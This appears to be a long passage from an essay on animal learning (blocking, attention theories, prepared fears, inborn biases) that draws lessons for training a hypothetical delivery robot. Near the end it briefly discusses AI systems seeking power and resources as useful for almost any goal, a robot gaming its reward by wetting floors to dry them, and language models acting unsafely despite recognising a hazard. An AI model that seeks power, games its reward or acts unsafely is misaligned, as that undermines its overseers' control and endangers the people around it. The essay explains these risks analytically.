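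In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) showed that earlier learning can have the same effect even when the neglected cue is conspicuous. He first taught rats to press a bar for food. From time to time, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin compared the number of presses during the cue, B, with the number in the three minutes before it, A. The ratio B/(A + B) is 0.5 if the cue makes no difference and 0 if the rat stops pressing.

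One group of rats received 16 pairings of the noise with shock, followed by eight pairings of the noise and light together with the same shock. A control group received only the eight combined pairings. When the light came on alone, the control group almost stopped pressing, with a ratio of 0.05, while the group that had already learned about the noise kept pressing almost as usual, with a ratio of 0.45. Both groups had received eight pairings of the light with shock, so pairing alone was not enough to make the rats respond to the light. Kamin proposed that animals learn about a cue only when the outcome surprises them, and the first group already expected a shock from the noise.

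This effect, called blocking, is one of the best-known findings in the psychology of learning, but it does not always replicate. Maes and colleagues (2016) failed to find it in 15 experiments that used established procedures. They suspected that journals had published the successes but not the failures. Soto (2018) replied that current theories predict such failures for the kinds of stimuli Maes and colleagues used. Even if Soto is right, blocking depends more on the choice of stimuli than Kamin's simple account implies.

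It is also unclear whether an animal that shows blocking has failed to learn about the added cue or has learned about it but doesn't use it. Blaisdell and colleagues (1999) presented the original cue without the outcome until rats stopped responding to it. The rats then began to respond to the blocked cue, so they must have learned something about it earlier. Holland (1999) found no such recovery in a similar experiment. The same uncertainty arises with neural networks, but an experimenter can swap a network's activity more easily than a rat's brain activity.

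### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea about surprise into an equation. It gives the change in a cue's strength, V, after each trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

The strength V is how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. The difference λ − ΣV therefore measures how surprising the outcome is. The rates α and β lie between 0 and 1, with α depending on the salience of the cue and β on the outcome. The equation has the same form as a rule that engineers use to train simple networks.

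Suppose λ is 100, β is 1 and a light already has a strength of 100. If a tone now accompanies the light, ΣV is 100 + 0, so the surprise is 100 − 100 = 0. The tone gains no strength, however salient it is and however many trials follow, which is called blocking.

If the light and the tone are both new, the first outcome is a complete surprise, which counts as 100. The light has an α of 0.5 and gains 0.5 × 100 = 50, while the tone has an α of 0.1 and gains 0.1 × 100 = 10. On the second trial the surprise has fallen to 100 − 60 = 40, so the light gains 20 and the tone gains 4.

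| Trial | Surprise | Light after the trial | Tone after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 78 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 81.2 | 16.2 |
| Limit | 0 | 83.3 | 16.7 |

The light gains five times as much as the tone on every trial, so it ends with five sixths of the total. The tone stops at about 17, although it would eventually have reached 100 if trained alone. This is called overshadowing. More of the same training does not correct it, because the animal already predicts the outcome perfectly.

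The rule treats α as a fixed property of the cue. That can't be quite right, if only because animals are born readier to connect some cues with some outcomes than with others. Edgell, Neace and colleagues found another complication in people. In *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, they asked 118 students to diagnose two invented diseases, X and O, from a picture that stood for the results of three medical tests. The picture varied in shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (larger or smaller). For each student, two of these three features mattered, and each of those two pointed to a particular disease 70% of the time. In earlier work, people had used the three features equally when only one of them mattered.

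After hundreds of trials, students for whom shape and size mattered still relied on shape more than twice as much as on size. The weights were 0.132 for shape and 0.058 for size, while the correct weight for each was 0.2. Each feature carried information that the other lacked, so under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a low α should only slow learning about a feature, because neglecting it leaves errors that keep increasing its strength.

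In those trials a circle usually meant disease O. When Edgell and colleagues reversed the pairing so that a circle usually meant disease X, the weight of shape fell from 0.132 to 0.027, most likely because a circle looks like the letter O. The salience of a feature therefore depended partly on what people had to predict from it.

### How earlier experience changes a cue

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also fails when a cue initially has no consequences. Lubow and Moore (1959) repeatedly showed sheep and goats a flashing light or a turning rotor with nothing following it, then paired it with a mild shock to the leg. The animals took longer to learn about the stimulus they had already seen than about a new one, an effect called latent inhibition. According to the rule, the first stage should have changed nothing. The animals expected nothing and nothing happened, so the surprise was 0 − 0 = 0. An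 animal with the robot's history of harmless wet floors would probably be slow to learn that wet floors had begun to matter.

Exposure without consequences can also make learning faster. Gibson, Walk and Tighe hung triangles and circles in rats' cages for 90 days, and these rats later learned to tell the shapes apart faster than rats that had never seen them. *Attention & Categorization* suggests that exposure helps animals perceive the details of a stimulus better, but also teaches them that it predicts nothing important in that place. Training the animals in a new setting allows the benefit to show, which would explain why it was usually found in experiments that moved them before training.

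Douglas Lawrence, in *Acquired Distinctiveness of Cues* (1949), tested whether animals learn more easily about a cue that has already been useful to them. His rats first had to choose between two alleys that differed in brightness, width or floor texture, and each rat used one of these features to find food. Later, the rats ran a T-shaped maze whose two arms looked the same on each trial. They had to turn one way if both arms were black, for example, and the other way if both were white. Rats that had used brightness in the first task learned this faster than rats that had used another feature.

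A habit of approaching black did not help in the second task, because on each trial either both arms were black or neither was. Lawrence concluded that the rats had learned to attend to brightness, separately from learning how to respond to it. If he was right, training an animal to attend to a feature in one task can help it learn another task in which the feature calls for different behaviour.

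But a cue can become more distinctive without any change in attention. In *Acquired Equivalence and Distinctiveness in Human Discrimination Learning*, Hall, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) taught people to associate geometrical figures with colours or words. The people then learned which of two movements to make for each figure. They did better when figures that shared an associate, such as the same colour, also required the same movement. In a third stage, the colours and words also called up the movements, although people had not been trained to respond to them this way. Seeing a figure presumably brought its colour to mind, and the movement became attached to the colour as well. Figures with different associates would then be easier to tell apart simply because they brought different things to mind. Lawrence's rats may have learned faster for this reason or because their attention changed,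 and faster learning alone cannot show which.

### Two theories of changing attention

Latent inhibition and acquired distinctiveness suggest that experience changes α itself. The two best-known theories of how it does so make nearly opposite predictions.

Nicholas Mackintosh (1975), in *A Theory of Attention*, proposed that α rises for the cue that best predicts the outcome and falls for the rest. For a cue A, let V_A be its own strength and V_X the combined strength of the other cues present. Then:

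- α rises if |λ − V_A| < |λ − V_X|, meaning that A predicts the outcome better than everything else does.
- α falls if |λ − V_A| ≥ |λ − V_X|, meaning that A predicts it no better.

When a tone is added to a light that already has a strength of 100, the error is 0 for the light and 100 for the tone, so the animal learns to ignore the tone. Latent inhibition follows because a cue without consequences is no better a predictor than the background.

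John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall (1980) argued that animals should not spend effort learning about a cue whose consequences they already know. In their theory, α on each trial is the size of the surprise on the previous one:

α on trial n = |λ − ΣV| on trial n − 1

In this equation, λ is at most 1. A new cue followed by a shock has a high α at first, but α falls towards zero as the animal comes to expect the shock. Blocking occurs because nothing surprising happens when the tone first appears with the light, so the tone's α drops sharply. The α of a cue that nothing follows also drops. In this theory the animal can still respond strongly to a cue whose α is low, because α affects only further learning.

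When a cue has been a perfect predictor for a long time, its α should be high in Mackintosh's theory and close to zero in Pearce and Hall's.

Lawrence's result favours Mackintosh's theory, because the rats learned faster about a feature that had reliably led to food. An experiment by Marsh also favours it, because an easy colour problem helped with a harder colour problem but an easy brightness problem did not. The benefit was specific to the kind of feature that had been useful, so practice at solving problems cannot explain it.

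Hall and Pearce (1979) gave rats many pairings of a tone with a weak shock, then made the shock stronger. These rats learned about the stronger shock more slowly than rats for which the tone was new. Under Mackintosh's theory, they should have learned faster, because the tone had been the best available predictor of shock. The result favours Hall and Pearce's own theory.

Wilson, Boumphrey and Pearce (1992) first exposed rats to a light that was always followed by a tone. For one group, the tone later failed to follow the light on some trials. When the light was then paired with food, this group learned about it faster than rats for which the light had remained a reliable predictor of the tone. The effect disappears when researchers disconnect parts of a circuit that includes part of the amygdala and the parietal cortex. In a later experiment, violating the expectations a cue had created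 about food also sped up learning when the same cue began to signal something unpleasant. The surprise seems to have changed how readily the animals learned about the cue in general, not just what they expected from it.

The two theories may apply to different tasks. An animal deciding what to do should rely on cues that have proved reliable, but an animal working out what predicts what has most to learn from cues whose consequences are uncertain. Many later theories therefore combine the two. Neither of the original two can entirely replace the Rescorla–Wagner idea. In both, α changes only after the animal has experienced the outcome, so an added cue should not be blocked on its first trial. But Balaz, Kasprow and Miller (1982) found blocking after a single trial with both cues.

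Animals can master the same task by attending differently, as Reynolds's two birds did, and group averages hide these differences. Most theories of learning hold that animals spread their attention over many features at first and then concentrate on the relevant ones. *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) describes diverse patterns of attention among pigeons learning categories, some concentrated and some spread out.

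### Making an ignored cue count

To get the pigeon that followed red to use shape instead, a trainer has to change the task so that following red leads to mistakes. More practice with the same two pictures won't help, because red already predicts the grain perfectly.

The simplest way to make an animal heed a cue is to remove the rival cue or make it useless. A trainer could show a bird a triangle and a circle equally often on red and on green, and reward only pecks at the triangle. Grain would then follow red only half as reliably as it followed the triangle, and the bird's errors would shift control of its pecking towards shape. In experiments where people sorted drawings of flowers by the angle between leaf and stem, starting with drawings that lacked the irrelevant features made learning very fast, and people then transferred almost perfectly to the full drawings. Doubling the difference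 between the angles worked equally well. Colouring the angle to draw people's eyes to it was much less effective, with a detectable effect for red and none for green.

Animals can also give up a strategy that has already earned them food. In *Perceptual Strategies of Pigeons to Detect a Rotational Centre*, pigeons learned to peck at the point around which a pattern of dots was turning. They first earned rewards by using local details of the pattern, but further training led them to abandon this strategy, and they seemed to shift to using the rotation of the whole pattern.

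Testing one feature more often can also shift attention towards it. In *Attentional Processes in Compound Stimulus Processing by Pigeons*, Sutton and Roberts review experiments in which pigeons saw a pattern of coloured lines and then had to pick out either the colour or the direction of the lines. When researchers tested one of these repeatedly, the birds got better at it and worse at the other. A designer who trains a system to attend to a neglected feature should therefore check that it still uses the features it used before.

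A surprising outcome can undo blocking. When Kamin made the shock stronger at the same time as he added the light, rats did learn about the light. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this result. If the noise has a strength of 100 and the stronger shock raises λ to 150, the surprise of 50 strengthens both the noise and the light. But Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh (1976) found that unexpectedly leaving out a shock could also reduce blocking. They trained rats to expect two shocks in quick succession, then omitted the second when they added a new cue. The rats learned to fear the new cue more than if both shocks had continued. According to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the new cue should have come to signal safety, because the outcome was milder than expected. Pearce and Hall's theory explains this result better, because a surprise in either direction keeps α high.

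Another method, called fading, starts with a cue the animal already uses and gradually replaces it with another. Herbert Terrace (1963), in *Errorless Transfer of a Discrimination across Two Continua*, first taught pigeons to peck at a red disc and not at a green one, which is easy for them. He then added a vertical line to the red disc and a horizontal line to the green one. Over many trials he dimmed the colours until only the lines remained. The pigeons still made almost no errors, although pigeons find the lines hard to learn directly. Other birds made many errors when the lines abruptly replaced the colours, even if they had first seen the two together.

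Adding lines to a colour that already predicts food did little by itself, as expected, since the same procedure produces blocking. Fading probably worked because the bird expects food less strongly when the colour is dimmer. The food is then slightly surprising, so the lines can gain strength on each trial while the bird still has enough colour to choose correctly. If the trainer removes the colour too quickly, the bird starts guessing before the lines control its choices.

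Fading can teach an animal a task that ordinary training fails to teach, but the animal may not learn the general rule. In *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule*, Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989) showed pigeons 80 pictures, each of a closed curve and a dot. The birds had to sort the pictures by whether the dot was inside the curve, and after 49 sessions they had failed to learn this. The researchers then coloured the inside of each curve bright red, later made it a darker red and finally turned it black like the background. The pigeons learned the task this way and could still do it once the red was gone, but they showed only a limited ability to sort pictures with new curves and new dot positions.

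### Pigeons that sorted breast tissue

The lights and tones in these experiments are simple, but a designer often cares about something much harder to define. Pigeons have no natural concern with whether a human tissue sample is cancerous, but Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) used food to give them one in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*.

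Each pigeon saw a microscope image of breast tissue on a touchscreen, pecked it several times and then chose between a blue and a yellow button, one for benign tissue and the other for malignant. A correct choice produced a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same image came back until the bird chose correctly. The birds trained on 24 images, half of them showing malignant tissue, with 144 trials a day. At low magnification, their accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 85% in 15 days. The researchers then trained them on rotated and mirrored versions of the images to discourage memorizing.

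A pigeon can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so the birds might have done well on 24 images just by memorizing them. Levenson and colleagues therefore mixed in 24 images that the birds had never seen, and gave food for either choice on these so that the birds could not learn the answers during the test. The pigeons were right on 87% of the familiar images and 85% of the new ones, and did about as well at higher magnifications. They had evidently learned something that the images of each type had in common.

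The pigeons may have been using colour, brightness or contrast rather than the structure of the tissue. The malignant samples tended to be darker, with more contrast, and colour could also differ between the two types. The researchers therefore trained four other pigeons on images in a single hue, with brightness and contrast made as equal as possible. These birds still learned to sort their training images. They also did better than chance on new ones, but significantly worse than the birds that had seen full colour. Structure or texture was therefore enough for some generalization, but the earlier birds had probably also used colour and brightness.

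When the researchers added up the four pigeons' votes on each single-hue image, the total separated benign from malignant tissue almost perfectly, and better than any one bird did. The birds therefore did not all make the same mistakes. They may have relied on different features, as Reynolds's pigeons did, but random lapses that cancelled out would also improve the combined result.

The same method gave mixed results with X-ray images of the breast. Four pigeons learned to spot tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer, and averaged 84% on familiar images and 72% on new ones over the last four days of testing. A second task was to tell benign lumps from malignant ones, which is hard even for radiologists. After 80 days of training, two birds reached about 80% on the training images and two about 60%, but even the two best had only memorized the images. The group averaged 71% on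 familiar images and 50% on new ones on the first day of testing, then 74% and 44% over the next four days.

With the same food reward, the pigeons therefore learned a rule that worked on new images in one task but only memorized the pictures in another. On the training images, the two best birds in the lump task scored nearly as well as those that had learned to sort tissue. The new tissue images were quite similar to the old ones. A pathologist had selected all of them from fairly clear cases at one medical centre, which had stained and scanned the samples in the same way. Accuracy of 85% shows that the pigeons generalized to other samples of that kind, but a bird that relied partly on the centre's stain could have passed the same test and failed on slides from another hospital.

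## Inborn guidance in animals, and machines given the same experience

Pairing a visible feature with food gave it a meaning for the pigeons trained to sort breast tissue. But animals learn some connections between a cue and an outcome after a single experience, and hardly learn others at all, even when they clearly sense both events. Evolution seems to have given animals a bias about which features to learn from, which the delivery robot lacks.

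### Taste and illness, light and shock

The psychologist John Garcia came across this bias in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the home cages had glass ones, so the plastic may have given the water a faint taste that the rats had learned to associate with feeling ill. When Garcia and his colleagues flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank far less of it.

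Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some rats ill with radiation or an injection, and gave others a shock to the feet. When they later tested each cue separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

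A difference in salience alone cannot explain this, because both groups should then have learned more about the more salient cue. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the salience parameter α would have to depend on the combination of cue and outcome.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers complained that it had too many treatments, and others that it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Again, shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

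A better objection is that neither experiment had a control group, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might make a rat wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make it wary of any new light or noise, even if the rat never connected the cue with the outcome. Domjan and Van Miller found both effects, but the wariness was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after an illness.

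They then ran an experiment whose results such wariness could not explain. Each rat had one session with a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, followed by illness or shock. The next day it received the other treatment, so every trained rat had experienced both. Four days later, the rats avoided the taste if illness had directly followed it and the light if shock had directly followed it. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the taste with shock or the light with illness.

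Adult rats might have learned the bias from experience, since every meal has a taste and then affects the stomach. So Gemberling and Domjan tested pups one day after birth. Newborn rats cannot yet see or hear, so the researchers used the feel of a smooth cardboard floor instead of a light. Illness made the pups avoid the taste but not the cardboard, and shock made them avoid the cardboard but not the taste. Domjan concludes that the bias probably has a strong genetic basis. He also estimates that fewer than a dozen studies have tested all four combinations of cue and consequence, even though the finding is famous.

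### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

A similar bias affects what monkeys learn from each other. Wild rhesus monkeys fear snakes. Most raised in a laboratory do not, but they quickly learn to fear them by watching a frightened monkey. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether laboratory-raised monkeys would learn to fear flowers in the same way.

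The researchers filmed monkeys reacting with intense fear to a live snake and a large toy snake. They then edited the tapes so that the same reaction appeared to be to a small toy snake on some tapes and to artificial flowers on others. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys, which had never encountered snakes or flowers, watched one version or the other in 12 sessions.

Before and after these sessions, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or artificial flowers to get a treat. Cook and Mineka timed each reach and counted signs of fear, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Monkeys that had watched the snake tapes now took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more fear. Those that had watched the flower tapes still reached over the flowers quickly.

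Monkeys could notice the filmed flowers, since in an earlier experiment they learned about as fast when the flowers signalled food as when the toy snakes did. But they failed to connect the flowers with fear, much as Garcia's rats failed to connect light with illness.

Cook and Mineka repeated the experiment on 20 monkeys with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each monkey saw both toys on tape, one with a terrified monkey and the other with a calm one. Monkeys that saw another monkey fear the crocodile came to fear it too. Those that saw a monkey fear the rabbit feared neither toy, although they had seen just as much fear and just as much of the crocodile. The monkeys therefore learned to fear the crocodile only when they saw it together with a frightened monkey.

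These monkeys inherited a readiness to learn a fear of snakes, not the fear itself. Cook and Mineka could not say how a monkey recognises a dangerous kind of animal that it has never met. It might inherit a template of a snake, or dangerous animals might share simpler properties, such as sliminess or sudden movement. The toys were not slimy and could not move, which counts against the second explanation, but Cook and Mineka did not think this clearly supported the first. The experiments used only two dangerous-looking toys and two harmless kinds of object, so they cannot show which visual feature made the difference.

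### The dispute over prepared fears in people

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people are biologically prepared to learn fears of things that threatened their ancestors. This would explain why phobias of snakes are common and phobias of electrical sockets are rare. Arne Öhman and his colleagues tested the idea by pairing pictures with mild shocks and measuring changes in the skin caused by sweating. After the shocks stopped, people responded to pictures of snakes and spiders for longer than to pictures of flowers or mushrooms.

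Later studies often failed to find this difference. A 2018 review by Åhs and colleagues found a significant result in only 10 of 27 tests. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objected that most of the studies were too small to detect a modest effect reliably, so they would often miss it even if it were real. Del Giudice concluded from the distribution of the significant results that the effect probably exists, but that selective reporting had inflated the early estimates. Without the studies from Öhman's group, the effect accounted for only about 1% of the relevant variation in people's responses. Finding it reliably would take between 100 and 230 participants, but the median study had 54. An effect this small may be too weak to explain phobias.

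Studies of where people look also give mixed results. In *Visual and behavioral responses to social and non-social threats*, a replication at three sites, people looked at snakes and angry faces sooner than at harmless targets, but they were no faster to press a button to report them.

The bias may not be specific to threats. In *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases*, Stussi combined data on 247 people from four experiments. The pictures were threatening (snakes or angry faces), pleasant (babies, happy faces or erotic images) or neutral. After being paired with a mild shock, both the threatening and the pleasant pictures kept producing a response for longer than the neutral ones.

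The model that fitted these data best had separate learning rates for shocks and for their absence. Suppose a person's expectation of a shock is 1, and each picture without a shock reduces it by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is 0.3, the expectation after six pictures is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. If it is 0.1, the expectation is still 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Stussi found lower learning rates for the absence of shocks with threatening and pleasant pictures than with neutral ones, but found no difference in how quickly people learned from shocks.

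Stussi proposes that people retain what they learn about anything relevant to their needs, goals or values. If so, evolution need not have supplied a list of ancient dangers. However, babies and potential mates also mattered to people's ancestors, so results from these pictures cannot distinguish relevance to a person's present concerns from relevance to past survival. Human adults, unlike Cook and Mineka's monkeys, have also heard about snakes all their lives. The evidence for inborn biases in learning is firmer in animals than in people.

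### How genes could favour a concept the brain has yet to learn

Genes could plausibly connect nausea with taste, because both reach the brain through dedicated nerves, but it is harder to see how they could do the same with concepts. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot refer directly to most of the concepts a person learns.

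Turner argues by analogy with artificial networks. A network trained on pictures may learn to recognise trees, but its representation of trees is hard to find because training does not put it in a predictable place. Turner thinks a growing brain is similar. A child gradually learns what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it will probably not be in a predictable place either. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear. Turner infers that genes cannot hardcode a great many human values and biases for the same reason.

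The delivery robot's engineers have the same problem if they try to build in a rule about wet floors before training, since nothing in the untrained network represents a wet floor. Unlike genes, though, the engineers can inspect the finished product, so they can use a probe to find the representation after training and connect it to the steering.

*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise the wider theory that Turner's argument is part of. Twin studies suggest that genes account for some of the differences between people's values and biases, which is evidence against the view that values come only from experience. But a heritable trait need not be hardcoded. Mathematical ability is partly heritable, though genes presumably don't encode algebra. Genes could influence how fast people learn or how rewarding they find company, and experience could turn those differences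 into different values.

A more direct objection is that genes could pick out a concept by its examples, without specifying where in the brain it will be. They could encode a rough pattern, such as the outline of a face, and a way to strengthen connections from whichever neurons are active when the pattern appears.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, distinguishes parts of the brain that learn almost everything from experience, such as the cortex, from older parts, where genes specify the circuits in some detail. In his account, the older parts have their own crude detectors. One might respond to small, dark, scuttling things by producing a jolt of fear.

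In Byrnes's account, the jolt is also a training signal. Other circuits learn to predict it from what the cortex is representing. After a few encounters, the learned concept of a spider is enough to produce fear, so a person can be frightened by a cobweb or by someone saying there is a spider in the bed, even though the detector responds to neither. Genes had to specify only the detector, the fear and the learning process.

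This arrangement would require less genetic information. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions. People have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons, so genes could hardly specify each connection separately.

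Engineers could copy the arrangement by putting a cheap moisture sensor under the robot. The sensor would respond only when the robot was already in water, but the robot could learn to predict the sensor's signal from its camera and so recognise wet patches ahead. If the engineers also subtracted reward whenever the robot predicted moisture, it would have a reason to turn away before reaching the water.

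But the robot would learn whatever predicted the signal in training. If most spills happened under the bright lights by the coffee machine, it might learn to avoid bright floors. Its learned concept could also differ from what the engineers care about, which is people slipping. A crude detector solves the problem only if the examples it picks out lead the learner to the right concept.

### Chicks that look for a face

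Newly hatched chicks show how such a detector can work in an animal. A chick needs to stay close to its mother but has never seen her. In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn gave chicks raised in the dark a choice between a stuffed hen and a version with its parts jumbled. The chicks preferred the intact hen, apparently because of its head and neck. But they were about as attracted to a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which eats chickens. Rosa-Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) later found that chicks without visual experience also prefer simple face-like patterns to similar ones that don't resemble faces.

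This preference is too crude to let a chick tell its mother from another hen. The chick learns to do that by imprinting, in which a young bird quickly becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees early in life. In nature, the nearest thing with a head and neck is nearly always the mother, so the inborn preference directs the chick's learning to her.

Damage to one part of a chick's forebrain can remove the imprinted preference while leaving the inborn attraction to hen-like objects intact. This suggests that the two preferences depend on separate mechanisms, as in Byrnes's proposal, although the inborn preference may guide learning mainly by changing where the chick looks and walks.

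### A program that learned to find hands

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) showed that a program could learn about hands from an equally crude start. Infants begin to recognise hands and follow other people's gaze early in life, but both are difficult to learn from video without guidance. Hands take up little of the picture and change shape constantly, so a learner looking for common patterns is likely to miss them.

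The program therefore began with a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image reaches a still patch that then moves or changes. Detecting these events requires only a record of where the image is changing, with no concept of a hand or even of an object. In videos of people handling things, the patch that moves first is usually a hand.

The program collected these patches and learned what they looked like and where they tended to be relative to other body parts, such as the face and arm. Each kind of knowledge helped extend the other, because the program could use a hand's usual position to find it in an unfamiliar pose, or a familiar pose to find it in an unusual position. Eventually it could find hands that were not moving anything, which the original detector did not respond to.

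Mover events also helped the program learn about gaze. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, so when a hand touched a cup, the direction from the person's face to the cup was probably the direction of gaze. The program paired images of faces with these directions and learned to estimate gaze from a face alone. Nobody labelled any hands or gaze directions, and the program learned better from mover events than from the other cues the researchers tried.

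This shows that a learner can acquire a concept from a much simpler inborn signal, though it does not prove that infants learn in the same way. Choosing the signal still took insight, because movement in general would also have picked out faces, doors and passing cars. Someone who wanted a robot to notice wet floors would need to find an equally simple signal that goes with wet floors just as reliably.

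The program also had no behaviour that its knowledge of hands could influence. A system can find a feature without acting on it, as the tests of language models in kitchens and offices showed. In animals, bodily needs help connect finding a feature to acting on it.

### Reward as a return to balance

An animal finds water very rewarding when it is thirsty and hardly rewarding when it has just drunk its fill. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers often give an outcome a fixed reward, which ignores the animal's changing needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculated reward from the state of the body.

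Each bodily variable, such as water or energy, has a set point, the level the body tends to maintain. For two variables with levels h₁ and h₂ and set points h₁* and h₂*, a simple version of their measure of the distance from balance is:

D = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²]

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of energy. Its distance from balance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it drinks 3 units of water, only the energy shortage remains, so the distance falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If it eats 4 units of food instead, the distance falls to 3 and the reward is 2.

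| Shortage before the action | Action | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 water, 4 energy | drink 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 water, 4 energy | eat 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 water | drink 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 energy | drink 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The same drink is worth 1, 3 or −1, depending on the animal's state. In the last row, the drink leaves the animal 3 units above its set point for water, farther from balance than before. Cues that predict water should therefore matter more to a thirsty animal, even if the cues stay the same.

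Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes this kind of reward also keeps its body as close to balance as it can. The proof assumes that later rewards count for less. If a reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of its value, two steps later for γ², and so on, the total reward is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms for each distance gives:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

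The animal cannot change D₀, its present distance from balance. It can increase the total only by reducing the later distances, and the earliest of these count most.

An animal feels rewarded long before it has digested its food, so Keramati and Gutkin proposed that it estimates the food's effect on its body from taste and other sensations. This could explain why saccharin is rewarding even though it supplies no energy. Sweet taste works as a crude inborn detector of sugar, and saccharin also triggers it.

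The equations do not require a body. The delivery robot's engineers could use two variables, the number of undelivered parcels and the area of corridor the robot has made wet, each with a set point of zero. Spreading water would then reduce the robot's reward. Rewarding the fall in distance from the set points also avoids a common mistake. A robot rewarded for each square metre it dried could get more reward by first wetting the floor. Here, the robot loses as much reward by making a mess as it gets by cleaning it up later, before any discount for the delay, so it gains nothing.

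But the engineers would still have to measure the wet area during training, and the robot would respond only to what they measured. If they measured only corridors, it might leave puddles on the stairs.

### Whether the origin of a set point matters

An animal's set points helped its ancestors survive, whereas the robot's would be numbers that engineers chose. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) treats this difference as fundamental. Like the theorists of relevance realization, he traces values to living things' need to keep producing and repairing themselves.

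Heylighen borrows the term "vicarious selectors" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for inborn mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Such mechanisms make mistakes, since some sweet fruits are poisonous. But animals whose mechanisms err systematically tend to die out, and evolution has added newer mechanisms that correct or support the older ones. In Heylighen's view, the mechanisms never combine into a single score.

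He argues that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". People select these systems for their usefulness, and a system's own survival plays no part in its decisions. If the power failed, for example, the program would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply.

The origin of a set point cannot affect behaviour by itself. If engineers wrote one robot's set points and program, and simulated evolution produced exactly the same ones for another, the two robots would act alike in every situation. Any difference in behaviour must come from the different mechanisms that evolution and engineering tend to produce.

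Natural selection has tested an animal's inborn responses over countless lives, while engineers may test a reward in a few hundred situations. Animals also have many partly independent checks on their behavior, so one faulty signal is less likely to mislead them completely. Engineers can narrow both gaps with more testing and more variables.

Heylighen's example of the power supply shows less than he suggests. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, although it has never had to survive in the wild. It acts on its need for power even if, as he could reply, that need serves its owner's purpose and not its own. The distinction may still matter to whether anything can be good or bad for the robot. The example also weakens his claim that people need not worry about AI systems seeking control. Electrical power and other resources are useful for almost any goal, so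 a system might pursue them without an evolved drive to compete.

Heylighen also accepts that language models absorb human values from text and can imitate human judgements very well, but he doubts that these values are as persistent and forceful as biological ones. The models that recognised a hazard but acted unsafely are consistent with his doubt. They do not show that only survival could supply what was missing.

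### Chicks and machines in the same room

Most comparisons of animals and machines leave it unclear whether a difference comes from the learner or from its experience. A chick differs from a network trained on photographs both in having an evolved brain and in what it has seen. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University separate these factors by raising chicks and training machines in matching surroundings.

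Researchers hatch chicks in darkness and move each one to a bare chamber with a screen on two opposite walls. During the first week, the chick sees only one object, a virtual one that turns through a limited range of views on a screen, and imprints on it. In the second week, one screen shows this object from new angles and the other shows an unfamiliar object. A chick that recognises the first object spends more time near it, so the researchers do not have to train the chick with food. Justin Wood (2013) found that chicks could recognise the object from views they had never seen.

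The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. An artificial agent moved around in it, and its camera recorded roughly what a chick would see. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) trained convolutional networks on such images, and Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did the same with transformers. Both kinds of network learned to recognise the object from new angles, although they had seen little else. This was evidence against the common view that networks need much more visual data than newborn animals.

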